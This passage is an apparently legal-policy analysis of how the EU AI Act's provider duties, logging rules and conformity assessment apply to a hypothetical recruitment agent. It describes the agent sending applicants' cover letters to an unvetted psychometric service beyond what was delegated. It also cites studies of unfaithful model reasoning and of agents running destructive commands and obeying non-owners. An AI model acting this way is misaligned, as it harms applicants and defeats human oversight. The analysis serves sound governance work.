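Whether the vendor has broken the law depends on how one reads two passages. Article 25(4) covers services "used or integrated" in the system, and a single request is a use. On this reading, the vendor is in breach from the first call. Oddly, so is the scoring service, because the duty to make an agreement falls on both. Recital 88, which explains the article, refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". This wording suggests that the vendor is not in breach, because it incorporated a directory but not the scoring service itself.

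Schnurr favours a narrow reading. Suppliers should have duties under Article 25(4) only if they have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise rules written for high-risk AI would spread to ordinary online services, and a search engine might owe compliance documents to every recruitment vendor whose agent had looked something up. Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their own conduct shows that they knew about such a use and accepted it. (Microsoft and Apple, which supported this paper too, supply many such services and would have fewer duties on this reading. That doesn't make it wrong.)

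The argument is convincing for search engines but weaker for the scoring service, whose output decided who got an interview. Schnurr also suggests that the more an input affects the system's risks, the more information a provider should be able to ask for, which seems right. But on the narrow reading, this principle applies only after the parties have a contract, so the calendar company would have to supply documentation while the scoring service would owe the vendor nothing.

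The duty to make an agreement is also somewhat circular, because it arises only between parties who already have one. This gives vendors a poor incentive, since a vendor that signs up three suppliers has three sets of agreements to maintain, while one that lets its agent look for tools has none. The vendor must still meet the Act's other requirements for the whole system, which limits what it gains.

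As an alternative to separate agreements with every supplier, Schnurr suggests a chain in which the vendor makes agreements with the companies it deals with directly, and each of them collects information from its own suppliers. A tool directory could be a link in this chain if its operator admitted only tools whose makers had accepted suitable terms. The vendor would then have to stop its agent from using tools found elsewhere, which would make the toolset much less open. Schnurr also lists a more modest option, in which suppliers publish basic information about their products. An agent's software could check this information before calling a tool, without any contract. This would help with a tool's stated purpose but not with confidential test results.

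### What each party knows

Even with all the agreements in place, model providers, system providers and deployers would know very different things, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen these gaps. Model providers generally have the most expertise and money, but system providers and deployers know more about where the agent works and what people use it for. A model provider can't fully foresee risks that arise only once somebody combines its model with certain tools in a certain workplace, so some risk management has to happen after deployment.

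The authors think the amended Article 25(2), with its duty to help a new provider, partly solves this. It probably helps less with agents that have open-ended toolsets. The duty begins only when somebody has become the new provider, and in the recruitment example nobody has. Their three-part chain also leaves out the tool supplier. The scoring service knows how it calculates conscientiousness, and the employer knows that it is hiring, but neither knows that the score decided the shortlist.

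Gardhouse and colleagues also note that American software companies have sometimes pushed risk management onto their users, who had little practical control. Agent vendors could do the same by writing contracts that make employers responsible for whatever tools the agent finds. Such a clause might affect who pays whom, but it would not make the employer the provider, because only the rebranding rule allows a contract to allocate the duties differently.

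### Roles in the recruitment example

The table follows the agent from its sale to the point where it hands part of its work to other agents, and adds some events to the story. Before the search for applicants begins, the employer uses a settings page to connect the agent to the employer's personnel database, which a software company runs. Later, the agent starts a sub-agent and passes work to another company's agent. "Clear" means that the Act's wording gives the answer, "arguable" means that the wording supports more than one answer, and "absent" means that the Act has no rule on the point.

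| Moment | Question | Answer | In the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Who is the provider, and who is the deployer? | The vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer | Clear |
| Sale | Must the vendor have an agreement with the model company? | Yes, even if the model is open-source | Clear |
| Employer connects its database | Does the employer become the provider? | Only if the connection is a substantial modification | Arguable |
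| Employer connects its database | Who needs an agreement with the database company? | The vendor, although the employer is the database company's customer | Arguable |
| Agent finds the scoring service | Who is the agent's provider now? | The vendor, by default | Arguable |
| Agent finds the scoring service | Who made the change, if it was one? | No rule for changes that nobody decided on | Absent |
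| Agent finds the scoring service | Does the service owe the vendor information? | Yes on the wording of Article 25(4), no on Schnurr's reading | Arguable |
| Agent finds the scoring service | Is the employer also a deployer of the service? | Possibly, if the service is an AI system in its own right | Arguable |
| Agent writes the ranking script | Who is responsible for the script? | The vendor, because the script is part of its system | Arguable |
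| Agent starts a sub-agent | Who is the sub-agent's provider? | The vendor, if the sub-agent runs inside its system | Arguable |
| Agent passes work to another company's agent | Who is the provider of the combination? | No rule for combinations formed at runtime | Absent |

Even the database connection, the most ordinary event here, causes trouble. If the vendor foresaw such connections in its assessment and instructions, the employer has only used the product and remains a deployer. Article 25(4) applies to providers, so any agreement it requires would be between the vendor and the database company, but the database company's contract is with the employer. On Schnurr's narrow reading, no agreement is necessary, and the vendor depends on whatever the employer chooses to pass on.

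The employer may also be the deployer of the scoring service. If the service is a high-risk AI system, somebody is presumably using it under their authority, most likely the employer. The employer would then have to follow instructions for use that it has never seen. One can object that nobody exercises authority over a system they don't know about. The Act gives no guidance on how much a deployer has to know.

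Unlike the scoring service, the script has no outside supplier, so Article 25(4) doesn't apply. It adds a score to years of experience, which is too simple to count as an AI system of its own, so it is part of the vendor's agent, even though nobody at the vendor wrote it or has seen it. The provider of a system is whoever "develops" it. Although one could argue that the vendor didn't develop this part, the vendor built the software that wrote the script and left it switched on, and nobody else would be responsible for the script if the vendor weren't.

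Sub-agents are similar as long as they stay within the vendor's own software. One that reads half the applications helps decide who gets an interview, so the Commission's draft guidelines would count it as part of the same system. Many agents are less self-contained. Schnurr describes a financial adviser made up of separate agents for data analysis, trading analysis, execution and risk evaluation, each possibly running on a different model. Their interactions can produce behaviour that tests of the individual models wouldn't reveal, so somebody has to assess the whole system.

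If one company assembles and sells such a group, it is the provider of the whole, and its difficulty is reaching agreements with all the suppliers. But when the recruitment agent finds another company's agent at runtime and gives it part of the job, no one has assembled the group. The second agent may then call a third. Schnurr's chain would require information to travel back through all of them, but Article 25(4) covers only the link between a supplier and the provider of the high-risk system.

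### Modifying the model

The vendor could also become the provider of the general-purpose model inside its agent. In guidelines of 18 July 2025, the Commission took the view that a company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the new version. As Schnurr summarises the test, the modification has to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than one third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) that went into training the original model.

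Few vendors will come anywhere near that. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and its maker used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, so that the threshold is 10²⁵. The vendor trains it further on 100,000 recruitment documents of 1,000 tokens each, or 10⁸ tokens in total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

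This is less than one 160,000th of the threshold.

Adding a tool lengthens the model's input but doesn't change its parameters, so it involves no training. Running the model also uses compute, but the threshold counts only compute used in training. An agent could therefore acquire a thousand tools, or write them itself, without making anyone the provider of a new model.

This is defensible, since the tools belong to the system and the Act has separate rules for changes to systems. But it means that compute doesn't show how much an agent has changed. In the example, the extra training might make the agent slightly better at reading CVs, while the scoring service, which required no training, let it make psychometric judgements about people.

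### The guidelines on responsibilities

Several of the "arguable" entries in the table could become clear if the European Commission explained how it reads Article 25. *Article 96* of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the duties in Articles 25 and 26, and separately on substantial modification, but sets no date for either. The Omnibus did add a deadline of 1 August 2027 for another set of guidelines, on how the Act fits together with older product-safety laws.

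In December 2025 the Commission announced that the AI Office would produce several guidelines during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*. One of the planned guidelines concerns responsibilities along the value chain, according to the list in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the Cypriot organisation EOC. The May 2026 consultation on the classification guidelines also invited comments on the value chain guidelines, the website humanxai (2026) reports. By early December 2026 the Commission had published neither a draft nor a final version of them.

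Article 25(4) also allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms for providers and their suppliers. These would mainly help vendors that know who their suppliers are.

The high-risk duties have not begun yet, and according to a Council of the EU document on the postponement, no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. But Schnurr wrote in June 2026 that AI companies were already asking suppliers for clarity about their high-risk duties, and that the late technical standards were making those conversations harder.

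## What must be logged, and can the logs show what an agent did?

Even if the vendor stays responsible for its recruitment agent, someone has to be able to find out what the agent did. The rejected applicant doesn't know that a psychometric score exists, and the employee who approved the emails may not know either, unless the software recorded it. The AI Act's record-keeping duties are meant to make a system traceable, meaning that someone can reconstruct from records what it did, on whose authority and with what effect.

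The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 for recruitment systems and changed some details of the technical documentation and of monitoring after the sale. It did not change what the rules on logs require.

### Automatic logs

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The consolidated text that Osborne Clarke published contains no list of events for most systems. Article 12 instead gives three purposes, and the system must be able to record whatever is relevant to them:

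- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after the sale
- letting the deployer monitor the system in operation

Only remote biometric identification systems have a minimum list of what must be logged. They must be able to record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. A face-recognition company can follow this list, but a recruitment vendor has to derive its own from the three purposes, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The vendor can manage this for the three tools it knows about.

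Read literally, Article 12 requires that a system be able to keep logs but leaves open whether anyone has to turn logging on. Lawmakers can't have wanted logging left off, since an empty log serves none of the three purposes. Article 13 also requires the instructions to explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

### How long the records last

Articles 19 and 26(6) give the provider and the deployer nearly identical duties. A record-keeping guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), quotes both. Each must keep the automatically generated logs, "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

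Who controls the logs depends largely on where the software runs. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor has the full log and the employer may see only a summary page. If the employer installed it on its own machines, the vendor may have no logs. Neither article obliges a company to obtain logs that someone else controls. The technology company Flux Point Studios points out that a system often outlasts the customer's subscription, so an employer that relies entirely on its vendor's logging could lose access when it changes supplier.

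Suppose the employer ran the search for applicants on 14 February 2028. If six months is long enough to keep recruitment logs, both companies may delete theirs in mid-August. Six months is probably too short, because an applicant could easily take that long to learn that there was something to complain about, but the companies make that judgement themselves, at least at first.

The Omnibus lets the AI Office order companies to retain all data the office needs to assess compliance. According to the European Union's text, this power covers only the systems that the AI Office supervises, and the vendor's agent isn't one of them. Even for a supervised system, an order to retain data can't recover a log that has already been deleted.

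Providers must keep technical documentation for much longer. Article 18 requires them to keep it available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, and Article 11 requires them to write it before the sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out its contents, which cover the system's design, purpose and testing, but not its day-to-day logs. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. AESIA finds only two points in Annex IV that explicitly concern records, one on test logs with signed test reports and the other on the arrangements for monitoring after the sale.

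An inspector who visited the vendor in 2030 would therefore find a full description of an agent with three tools, and possibly no mention of the fourth. The duty to keep the documentation up to date only partly helps, because Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes made by the provider, and the vendor didn't add the scoring service. Annex IV also requires a description of how the system can interact with outside software, so the vendor should at least have documented the tool directory.

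### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 could give the vendor the missing information. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, which may well include a psychometric-scoring service.

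This duty fits agents better than any other record-keeping rule in the Act, because it concerns what the system does after the sale. But the vendor can only analyse the data it receives. A vendor with 500 customers would need an automatic way to learn which new tools their agents had called, and employers may hesitate to send a supplier records about job applicants.

Under the original Act, the European Commission would have imposed a template for the monitoring plan. The European Union removed that power in the Omnibus so that providers could fit their plans to their own organisations. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start. This may be a loss for the regulation of agents, because a compulsory template could have settled whether a provider must collect data on tools its agent newly finds.

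### Whether a tool call is an event

Most advice on logging is written for systems that take an input and return an output. The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, recommends logging each input-output step and tracking the versions of the data behind the model, partly so that the provider can detect drift. This is sensible for a program that sorts CVs, but a single run of an agent may contain hundreds of these steps, and the important one may be a request to another company's software.

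AESIA's guide lists 19 kinds of information that logs often contain, including the model's version, the source of the input data, the outputs, and details of user authentication and authorisation. Its closest example to recruitment is a system for promoting staff, whose log contains the candidates' profiles and scores, the users who took each action, and the reasons for the final decisions. A vendor that followed this example would record the psychometric scores, and probably where they came from. But the guide doesn't mention tool calls, so the vendor might not record what the agent sent to get the scores.

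Under Article 12, the case for logging is strongest for the first call to a tool that the vendor never assessed, because the system must be able to record events relevant to identifying situations that "may" result in a substantial modification. That call therefore belongs in the log even if a court later decides that the new tool did not substantially modify the system. For routine calls, such as the hundredth call to the calendar, a vendor could reasonably log only the failures.

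Article 12 less clearly requires logging a call's arguments (the details the agent sends with it) and its result. Judging the risk of calling the scoring service requires knowing that the agent sent it cover letters, but the log might only need to note that fact, not include the letters. The case for logging the permission that the agent used is weaker, because Article 12 doesn't mention authority. The model's written reasoning isn't needed to establish what happened, but a vendor might still keep it because Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output.

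### The draft logging standards

A technical standard could settle these questions in much more detail than the Act does. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one, prEN 18229-1, as the first part of their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). An earlier draft also covered transparency and human oversight, but the version released for public enquiry in May 2026 is titled only "Logging".

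The draft's table of contents suggests that the drafters have considered several of the problems above. It lists clauses on the concept of an event, on continually reassessing which events to log, on events that indicate a possible substantial modification, and on privacy. No heading mentions tools or agents. The German engineering association VDE explains that the draft distinguishes changes in internal factors, such as performance or data, from changes in external ones, such as users or the environment. A tool that an agent finds online could plausibly be classed as either internal or external.

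The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging events in any AI system. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the standard includes an information model for log entries. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as the technical foundation and the European draft as its connection to the AI Act. In June 2026 neither standard was finished, though the international one had reached its final draft.

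A factsheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the quality-management standard as published in 2026 and the logging standard as still under development. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews a published standard against the Act. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply only after the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it.

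To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed certain AI standards to skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that this shortcut applies to six of the most delayed drafts, which probably include the logging standard. If so, anyone who asked for a rule on tool calls during the enquiry may have to wait for the second edition.

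### A log of the recruitment run

The log below covers the agent's activity on the morning of 14 February 2028. In this hypothetical example, the vendor records everything it can, but the scoring service's operator doesn't regard its service as high-risk and keeps only billing records.

"Clear" means a vendor could hardly omit the line and still serve one of Article 12's purposes, and "arguable" means the vendor could defend omitting it.

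| Line | Time | Entry | Under Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:04 | Employee HR-27 starts the task: arrange interviews with the five best applicants for job 311 | Arguable |
| 2 | 09:02:31 | 40 of 200 applications meet the requirements | Clear |
| 3 | 09:02:38 | Model's stated reasoning: the 40 are too close to separate, and a personality measure would help | Arguable |
| 4 | 09:02:44 | Agent searches the directory and picks a psychometric-scoring service, which is not one of its three assessed tools | Clear |
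| 5 | 09:02:51 | Agent calls the scoring service | Clear |
| 6 | 09:02:51 | Arguments: full text of 40 cover letters | Arguable |
| 7 | 09:02:51 | Permission: the employer's general account for online services | Arguable |
| 8 | 09:02:52 | Inside the service: version of the scoring model, and what in applicant 117's letter produced the score | No party holds it |
| 9 | 09:02:58 | Result: 40 scores, including 71 for applicant 117 | Arguable |
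| 10 | 09:03:20 | Agent writes and runs a ranking script: score plus years of experience | Clear |
| 11 | 09:03:21 | Ranking: fifth place has 76 points; applicant 117 is sixth with 75 | Clear |
| 12 | 09:41:10 | HR-27 approves 5 invitations and 195 rejections in one batch | Arguable |
| 13 | none | Decision to give the applicants a psychometric test, with reasons | No party holds it |

Lines 4 and 10 change how the agent selects people, so they are relevant to whether there has been a substantial modification. Lines 2 and 11 contain the outcomes that the employer has to monitor. A sensible vendor would log lines 1 and 12 too, but Article 12 only arguably requires them. It expressly requires a system to record each use and the people who checked the result only in its list for biometric systems.

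With the whole log, an investigator can establish that the psychometric score decided the outcome for applicant 117, even though the employer never asked for one. The applicant had four years of experience and a score of 71, which makes 75 points, and two more points from the scoring service would have put them in the top five. Without line 9, which the vendor could defend omitting, the investigator can no longer work this out directly.

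If the service in line 8 counted as a high-risk system, its operator would have its own logging duties, but Article 12 does not guarantee that the log would explain a particular score.

### Who authorised the scoring

The investigator would also want to know who authorised the scoring of applicant 117, on what basis and for what purpose. Line 7 records that the agent used the employer's account, so the service had no reason to refuse, but this doesn't establish who authorised the scoring. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that request is permissible. An agent can hold a valid credential and still do something that nobody delegated to it. Employee HR-27 asked for interviews with the best applicants, and it is unclear whether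 that includes testing their personalities.

More logging wouldn't fill line 13. Nobody made the decision, so there was nothing to record.

Surapani and colleagues would address the problem at the moment of the tool call. Their record of each call would contain the chain of people and software that passed authority along, the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope of what the person delegated, the time and session, and evidence of where the instructions came from. For the call at 09:02:51, the vendor could complete nearly all of this record but would have to leave the scope blank. The chain runs from HR-27 through the employer and the agent to the service, and the evidence includes the directory's description of the tool.

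A blank scope is useful if software checks the record before the call goes out, because the software can stop when it finds the blank and ask HR-27. The answer would become the missing line 13. The scheme also tracks authority separately from information. The service's description in the directory may influence what the agent does, but it can't give the agent permission to do it.

The evidence for all this is a literature review by Surapani and colleagues, who selected 89 sources from about 180. They report that few documented deployments make actions traceable to a person, keep them within what that person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards. They consider runtime enforcement one of the main unsolved problems. The review is therefore good evidence that most of the parts exist, but much weaker evidence that an employer could buy them and get a complete trace.

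### The model's stated reasoning

Line 3 of the log comes closest to showing the basis for the scoring. It may not be the agent's reason, though, because a model's written reasoning is also model output and can leave out what determined the choice.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are far behind today's, and a multiple-choice question needs less written reasoning than a long task with tools, so the percentages may not carry over to a recruitment agent. But they are low enough that an investigator shouldn't rely on line 3 alone.

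Suppose the agent picked the scoring service mainly because the directory listed it first. The reasoning might never mention this, but a copy of the directory's reply would let an investigator test the idea by running the same step again with the list in a different order. For that reason, what the model received is usually more valuable in a log than its explanation. The explanation is still worth having when it is incriminating. If the model wrote that an applicant's career break suggested poor health, nobody would need to prove that it wrote down everything else. (Some model companies pass on only a summary of the reasoning, in which case the vendor can't log the original.)

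### Traces across several companies

No single line in the log looks alarming. The employer lets the agent read applications and call online services. The trouble is that it did one after the other, and so sent applicants' letters to a company nobody had checked. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that the thing to govern is therefore the whole path of an agent's steps. They define a policy as a function:

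probability of a violation = policy(agent, path so far, proposed next step, state of the organisation)

The employer could write a policy that returns 1 whenever the path includes reading applications and the next step sends text to an unapproved company. The software would then block the step or ask a person. An ordinary access rule can't do this because it ignores the path, and an instruction in the model's prompt only makes a bad path less likely. To apply such policies, the software has to record the type, input and output of every step, which is considerably more than Article 12 clearly requires.

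Some violations are visible only when the actions of several agents are viewed together. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a bank with one agent that advises on deals and another that trades, separated by rules on confidential information. The advising agent reads about a pending deal and then gives the trading agent a task. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only someone who can see what both agents did can detect the problem.

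The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. It also depends on one organisation seeing all the paths. That is plausible inside a bank, but the scoring service is a separate company and has no reason to send its records to the employer.

Engineers commonly link records from different programs by attaching the same identifier to every request in a task. Web software has a standard for this, called Trace Context. If the agent had sent such an identifier with the 40 letters, and the service had stored it, an investigator could match the two companies' records in minutes. But the Act doesn't require a common identifier or log format. Articles 19 and 26(6) also don't cover the model company, which is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system and can delete its copy of the exchange whenever its contracts allow.

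The vendor can write log-sharing into its agreements with the suppliers it knows, such as the calendar company. It has no agreement with the scoring service, so the trace stops there, where the investigator most needs it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act if nobody can trace its drift. If that is right, a vendor that can't trace activity outside its own software should restrict the agent to tools that return adequate records.

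### Full logs and data protection

If a vendor recorded everything and decided later what to keep, the log in the example would contain the full text of 40 cover letters, in addition to the copies at the employer, the model company and the scoring service. People mention illnesses, children and religious work in such letters. The GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

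When the AI Act and data protection law conflict, data protection law generally prevails. The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies "unless provided otherwise", in particular in EU data protection law, and under the Omnibus the AI Act still leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two specific exceptions. A legal duty to log can justify keeping personal data, but only as much as the duty requires. Because Article 12 is so vague, the vendor could break the AI Act by logging too little or the GDPR by logging too much. AESIA tells companies to decide a log's scope in advance, control access to it and document its deletion. This is sound advice, but it doesn't settle whether the log should include the letters.

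Checking for discrimination makes this harder. To find out whether the scoring service marks down disabled people, someone needs to know which applicants are disabled. One of the two exceptions, the new Article 4a, lets providers and deployers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, won't do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

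A reasonable compromise for the arguments of a tool call is to log the applicant's number, the type of document, the recipient, and a hash, a short code that software computes from the text and that changes if a single character does. The letter stays in the employer's files. If the employer later deletes it, applicant 117 can produce an identical copy, and the hash will show that this was the letter the service scored. Nobody can read the letter from the log, but the entry still counts as personal data as long as someone can link it to the applicant.

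A hash of the model's reasoning is not enough, because an investigator has to be able to read the reasoning itself. That reasoning may repeat sensitive details from the letters or include guesses about an applicant's health or family. Software could remove such passages before storing the text, but it might delete the only sentence showing that the agent had considered an applicant's illness.

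## Can a conformity assessment cover tools the agent has not yet used?

Even a complete log only helps applicant 117 after the rejection. The AI Act's main safeguard against a bad decision is the conformity assessment, which happens before the sale. At that point the recruitment agent has three tools, and the vendor has never heard of the scoring service.

### Who carries out the assessment

The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control for recruitment and every other use in Annex III except biometrics. The provider assesses its own system, and no outside body takes part. Under Annex VI of the Act, the provider checks its quality management system, uses the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its monitoring after the sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and adds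 the CE mark.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that no regulator has to approve the system before it is sold. The vendor alone therefore decides whether to examine the tool directory before then.

Outside assessors, called notified bodies, come into two kinds of case:

- Biometric systems. The provider can choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards in full, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue as a substitute. If neither exists, or the provider applied only part of a standard, it must go to a notified body.
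- Products such as medical devices and lifts. The manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. Where the product law lets a manufacturer that follows standards do without an outside body, it keeps this option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

The European Union rewrote the product rules in the Digital Omnibus. Notified bodies that already assess these products can also assess the AI inside them, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office is generally responsible for any outside assessment and delegates the work to a notified body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) examines how the choice of procedure affects the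 requirements that assessors must meet.

The European Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment systems without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. An outside assessor would probably ask why the directory was switched on, but would still have no list of tools to test.

### What the vendor has to show

The requirements are in Articles 9 to 15. The Omnibus changed details of Articles 10 and 11 but not the text of the others.

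| Article | What the provider must show | The difficulty with a tool found later |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | It has identified foreseeable risks, reduced them, and tested the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance | The vendor can foresee that the agent will find tools, but not which ones |
| 10 | Its data are relevant and representative, and it has looked for harmful bias | Another company holds the data behind the psychometric scores |
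| 11 | The documentation describes the system and its tests | The documentation describes three tools |
| 12 | The system can log relevant events | The scoring service keeps its own records, or none |
| 13 | The instructions explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations | The vendor can't explain the limitations of a service it doesn't know |
| 14 | People can understand, monitor, override and stop the system | The agent may use the tool before anyone notices it |
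| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are appropriate and stay consistent | The shortlist now depends on another company's scores |

These duties apply even if the vendor never expected the agent to use the scoring service. The vendor left the directory on, so it could easily foresee that the agent would find some untested tool there, and Article 9 covers foreseeable risks.

Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues think this leaves out harms that emerge from an agent's real-world behaviour and that its provider didn't anticipate. That may be true of some agents, but the limit doesn't help this vendor much, because switching off a directory is a simple design choice.

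### Counting the sequences

Testing everything the agent might do is out of the question even when the tools are known. Leave aside the arguments of each call and count only which tool the agent calls at each of five steps:

- With 10 tools there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible chains.
- With 50 tools there are 50⁵ = 312,500,000.

At one minute per chain, a single machine would need about 69 days for the first set and 594 years for the second. A rich company could run 10,000 tests at once and finish the second set in about three weeks. But the same model can respond differently to the same input, so one run of each chain wouldn't prove much.

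Adding one tool to the recruitment agent could leave most of its possible five-call chains untested. With three tools, there are 3⁵ = 243 such chains, and the vendor could test them all. A fourth tool raises the total to 4⁵ = 1,024, and the earlier tests would not cover the 781 chains (76%) that use the new tool at least once. Many of these chains would be pointless, and the agent would never follow them.

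If the agent can discover tools, no fixed number can replace the 50, because the directory may list different services tomorrow. If the agent can write its own tools, they can be almost any program.

These numbers somewhat overstate the problem, because the Act doesn't require a provider to test every chain. Article 9 refers to "probabilistic thresholds", which a provider can check with a sample of runs. By a common statistical rule, if 3,000 independent and representative runs produce no serious failure, the provider can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. This holds whether there are 243 possible chains or 312.5 million.

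However, it works only if the test runs resemble the runs customers will later make, and the vendor can't take a representative sample of tools that don't exist yet. An open-ended toolset is therefore hard to assess mainly because nobody knows what will be in it, rather than because of the number of combinations.

### Assessing limits instead of sequences

A vendor can avoid much of this problem by assessing what the agent is unable to do. The three main ways to restrict an agent are withholding permissions through software outside the model, listing the classes of action it may take, and requiring a person to approve any irreversible action.

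Nannini and colleagues argue that these restrictions should be placed outside the model. In their view, an instruction in a prompt not to delete files isn't a security control, because the model may ignore it or an attacker may manipulate the model into disregarding it. The software should instead give the model no delete function. An agent that summarises emails, for example, needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything.

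They would also stop an agent from doing anything the person it works for couldn't do. They suggest issuing login credentials only for the action the agent is about to take, and cutting its permissions when it is handling text from an untrusted source.

Limits like these are much easier to test than chains of calls. A rule that considers only the proposed call gives the same answer whatever the agent did before. With 50 tools and 6 such rules, the vendor has 300 combinations to check instead of 312.5 million. If the rules also depend on one fact about the past, such as whether the agent has already read any applications, the number doubles to 600. (Different arguments would require more checks, but the number no longer multiplies with every step.)

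A conformity assessment can also cover tools that nobody has seen, in the sense that it can test a rule that applies to them. For example, the vendor can test whether its software blocks applicants' data from going to any company outside an approved list, without knowing which companies the agent will find.

There is less evidence on how well such limits work in practice. Nannini and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents with email, persistent memory and command-line access carried out destructive commands and obeyed people who weren't their owners. They also cite a survey of attacks that found current defences don't stop a compromise from spreading between tools, or an agent from doing harm with its legitimate permissions. This is good evidence that agents need limits, but the paper is a legal analysis and doesn't measure how an agent with the recommended limits performs.

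Nannini and colleagues derive the permission limits from the Act's cybersecurity requirement, which they cite as Article 15(4). In the Act's text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the Omnibus changes, that requirement is in Article 15(5), while Article 15(4) covers robustness.

Article 15(5) mainly concerns unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's weaknesses. The recruitment agent found the scoring service by itself during its normal work, without an attacker, so Article 15(5) doesn't clearly require the vendor to block the call. Article 9 is a better basis for a duty to block it, because it requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, whether or not there is an attacker.

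The difference between Articles 9 and 15(5) of the AI Act matters more since the Omnibus. Under the new Article 42(3), as adopted, a system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5) if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. A vendor could meet that requirement this way and still have to decide under Article 9 whether its agent should choose its own tools.

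### The limits applied to the recruitment agent

The table shows how five possible limits would apply to three events from the morning of 14 February 2028, if each were the only limit and the software enforced it correctly.

| Limit | 40 letters go to the scoring service | Agent runs its ranking script | Rejections go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has no more access than employee HR-27 | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
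| The vendor switches off the tool directory | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| The vendor switches off code execution | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| The agent may only read applications, use the calendar and draft emails | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| A person approves irreversible actions | Stopped only if the list includes sharing data | Not stopped | Paused, then approved |

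The first limit would keep HR-27 out of the payroll files, but it fails because it would not stop the agent from combining two permitted steps. HR-27 was presumably allowed to read the letters and to use the employer's account for online services.

Approval depends on how the vendor defines an irreversible action. Nannini and colleagues give four examples: emailing third parties, making payments, changing live databases and deploying code. Sending 40 cover letters to an unknown company through a tool call has much the same effect as emailing them, and the letters may be impossible to recall. But if the vendor's definition just copied the four examples, it might not cover that tool call.

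Approval also depends on what the person sees. HR-27 approved all 195 rejections in one batch and saw no sign that a personality score had decided some of them. If the software had requested approval at 09:02 to send 40 applicants' letters to an untested company for psychometric scoring, HR-27 would have had a fair chance of noticing the problem.

None of the five limits would stop the model from judging personality on its own. It has to read the cover letters to do its job, and without calling any tool it could rank the 40 applicants by how conscientious they sound. Applicant 117 might then lose the interview for the same bad reason. The limits would at least keep the letters away from the scoring company, but complying with them doesn't show that a shortlist is fair. The vendor could have tested the model's own judgement before the sale.

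Strict limits also make the agent less useful. With all of them on, it might have reported back to HR-27 that 40 people were about equally good. That would arguably have been the right result, but customers buy agents to avoid such interruptions, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent. Nannini and colleagues partly address this by pausing only the steps that depend on the unapproved action. For example, the agent could check the interviewers' diaries while HR-27 decides about the scoring.

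### Accuracy without a correct answer

Article 15 requires the provider to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how the provider measured that accuracy. Gardhouse and colleagues find that this presumes there is a correct answer. The requirement suits an image-recognition system, which its provider can test on labelled pictures, but not an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. Such an agent has to weigh efficiency against fairness and local priorities, and reasonable people would weigh them differently.

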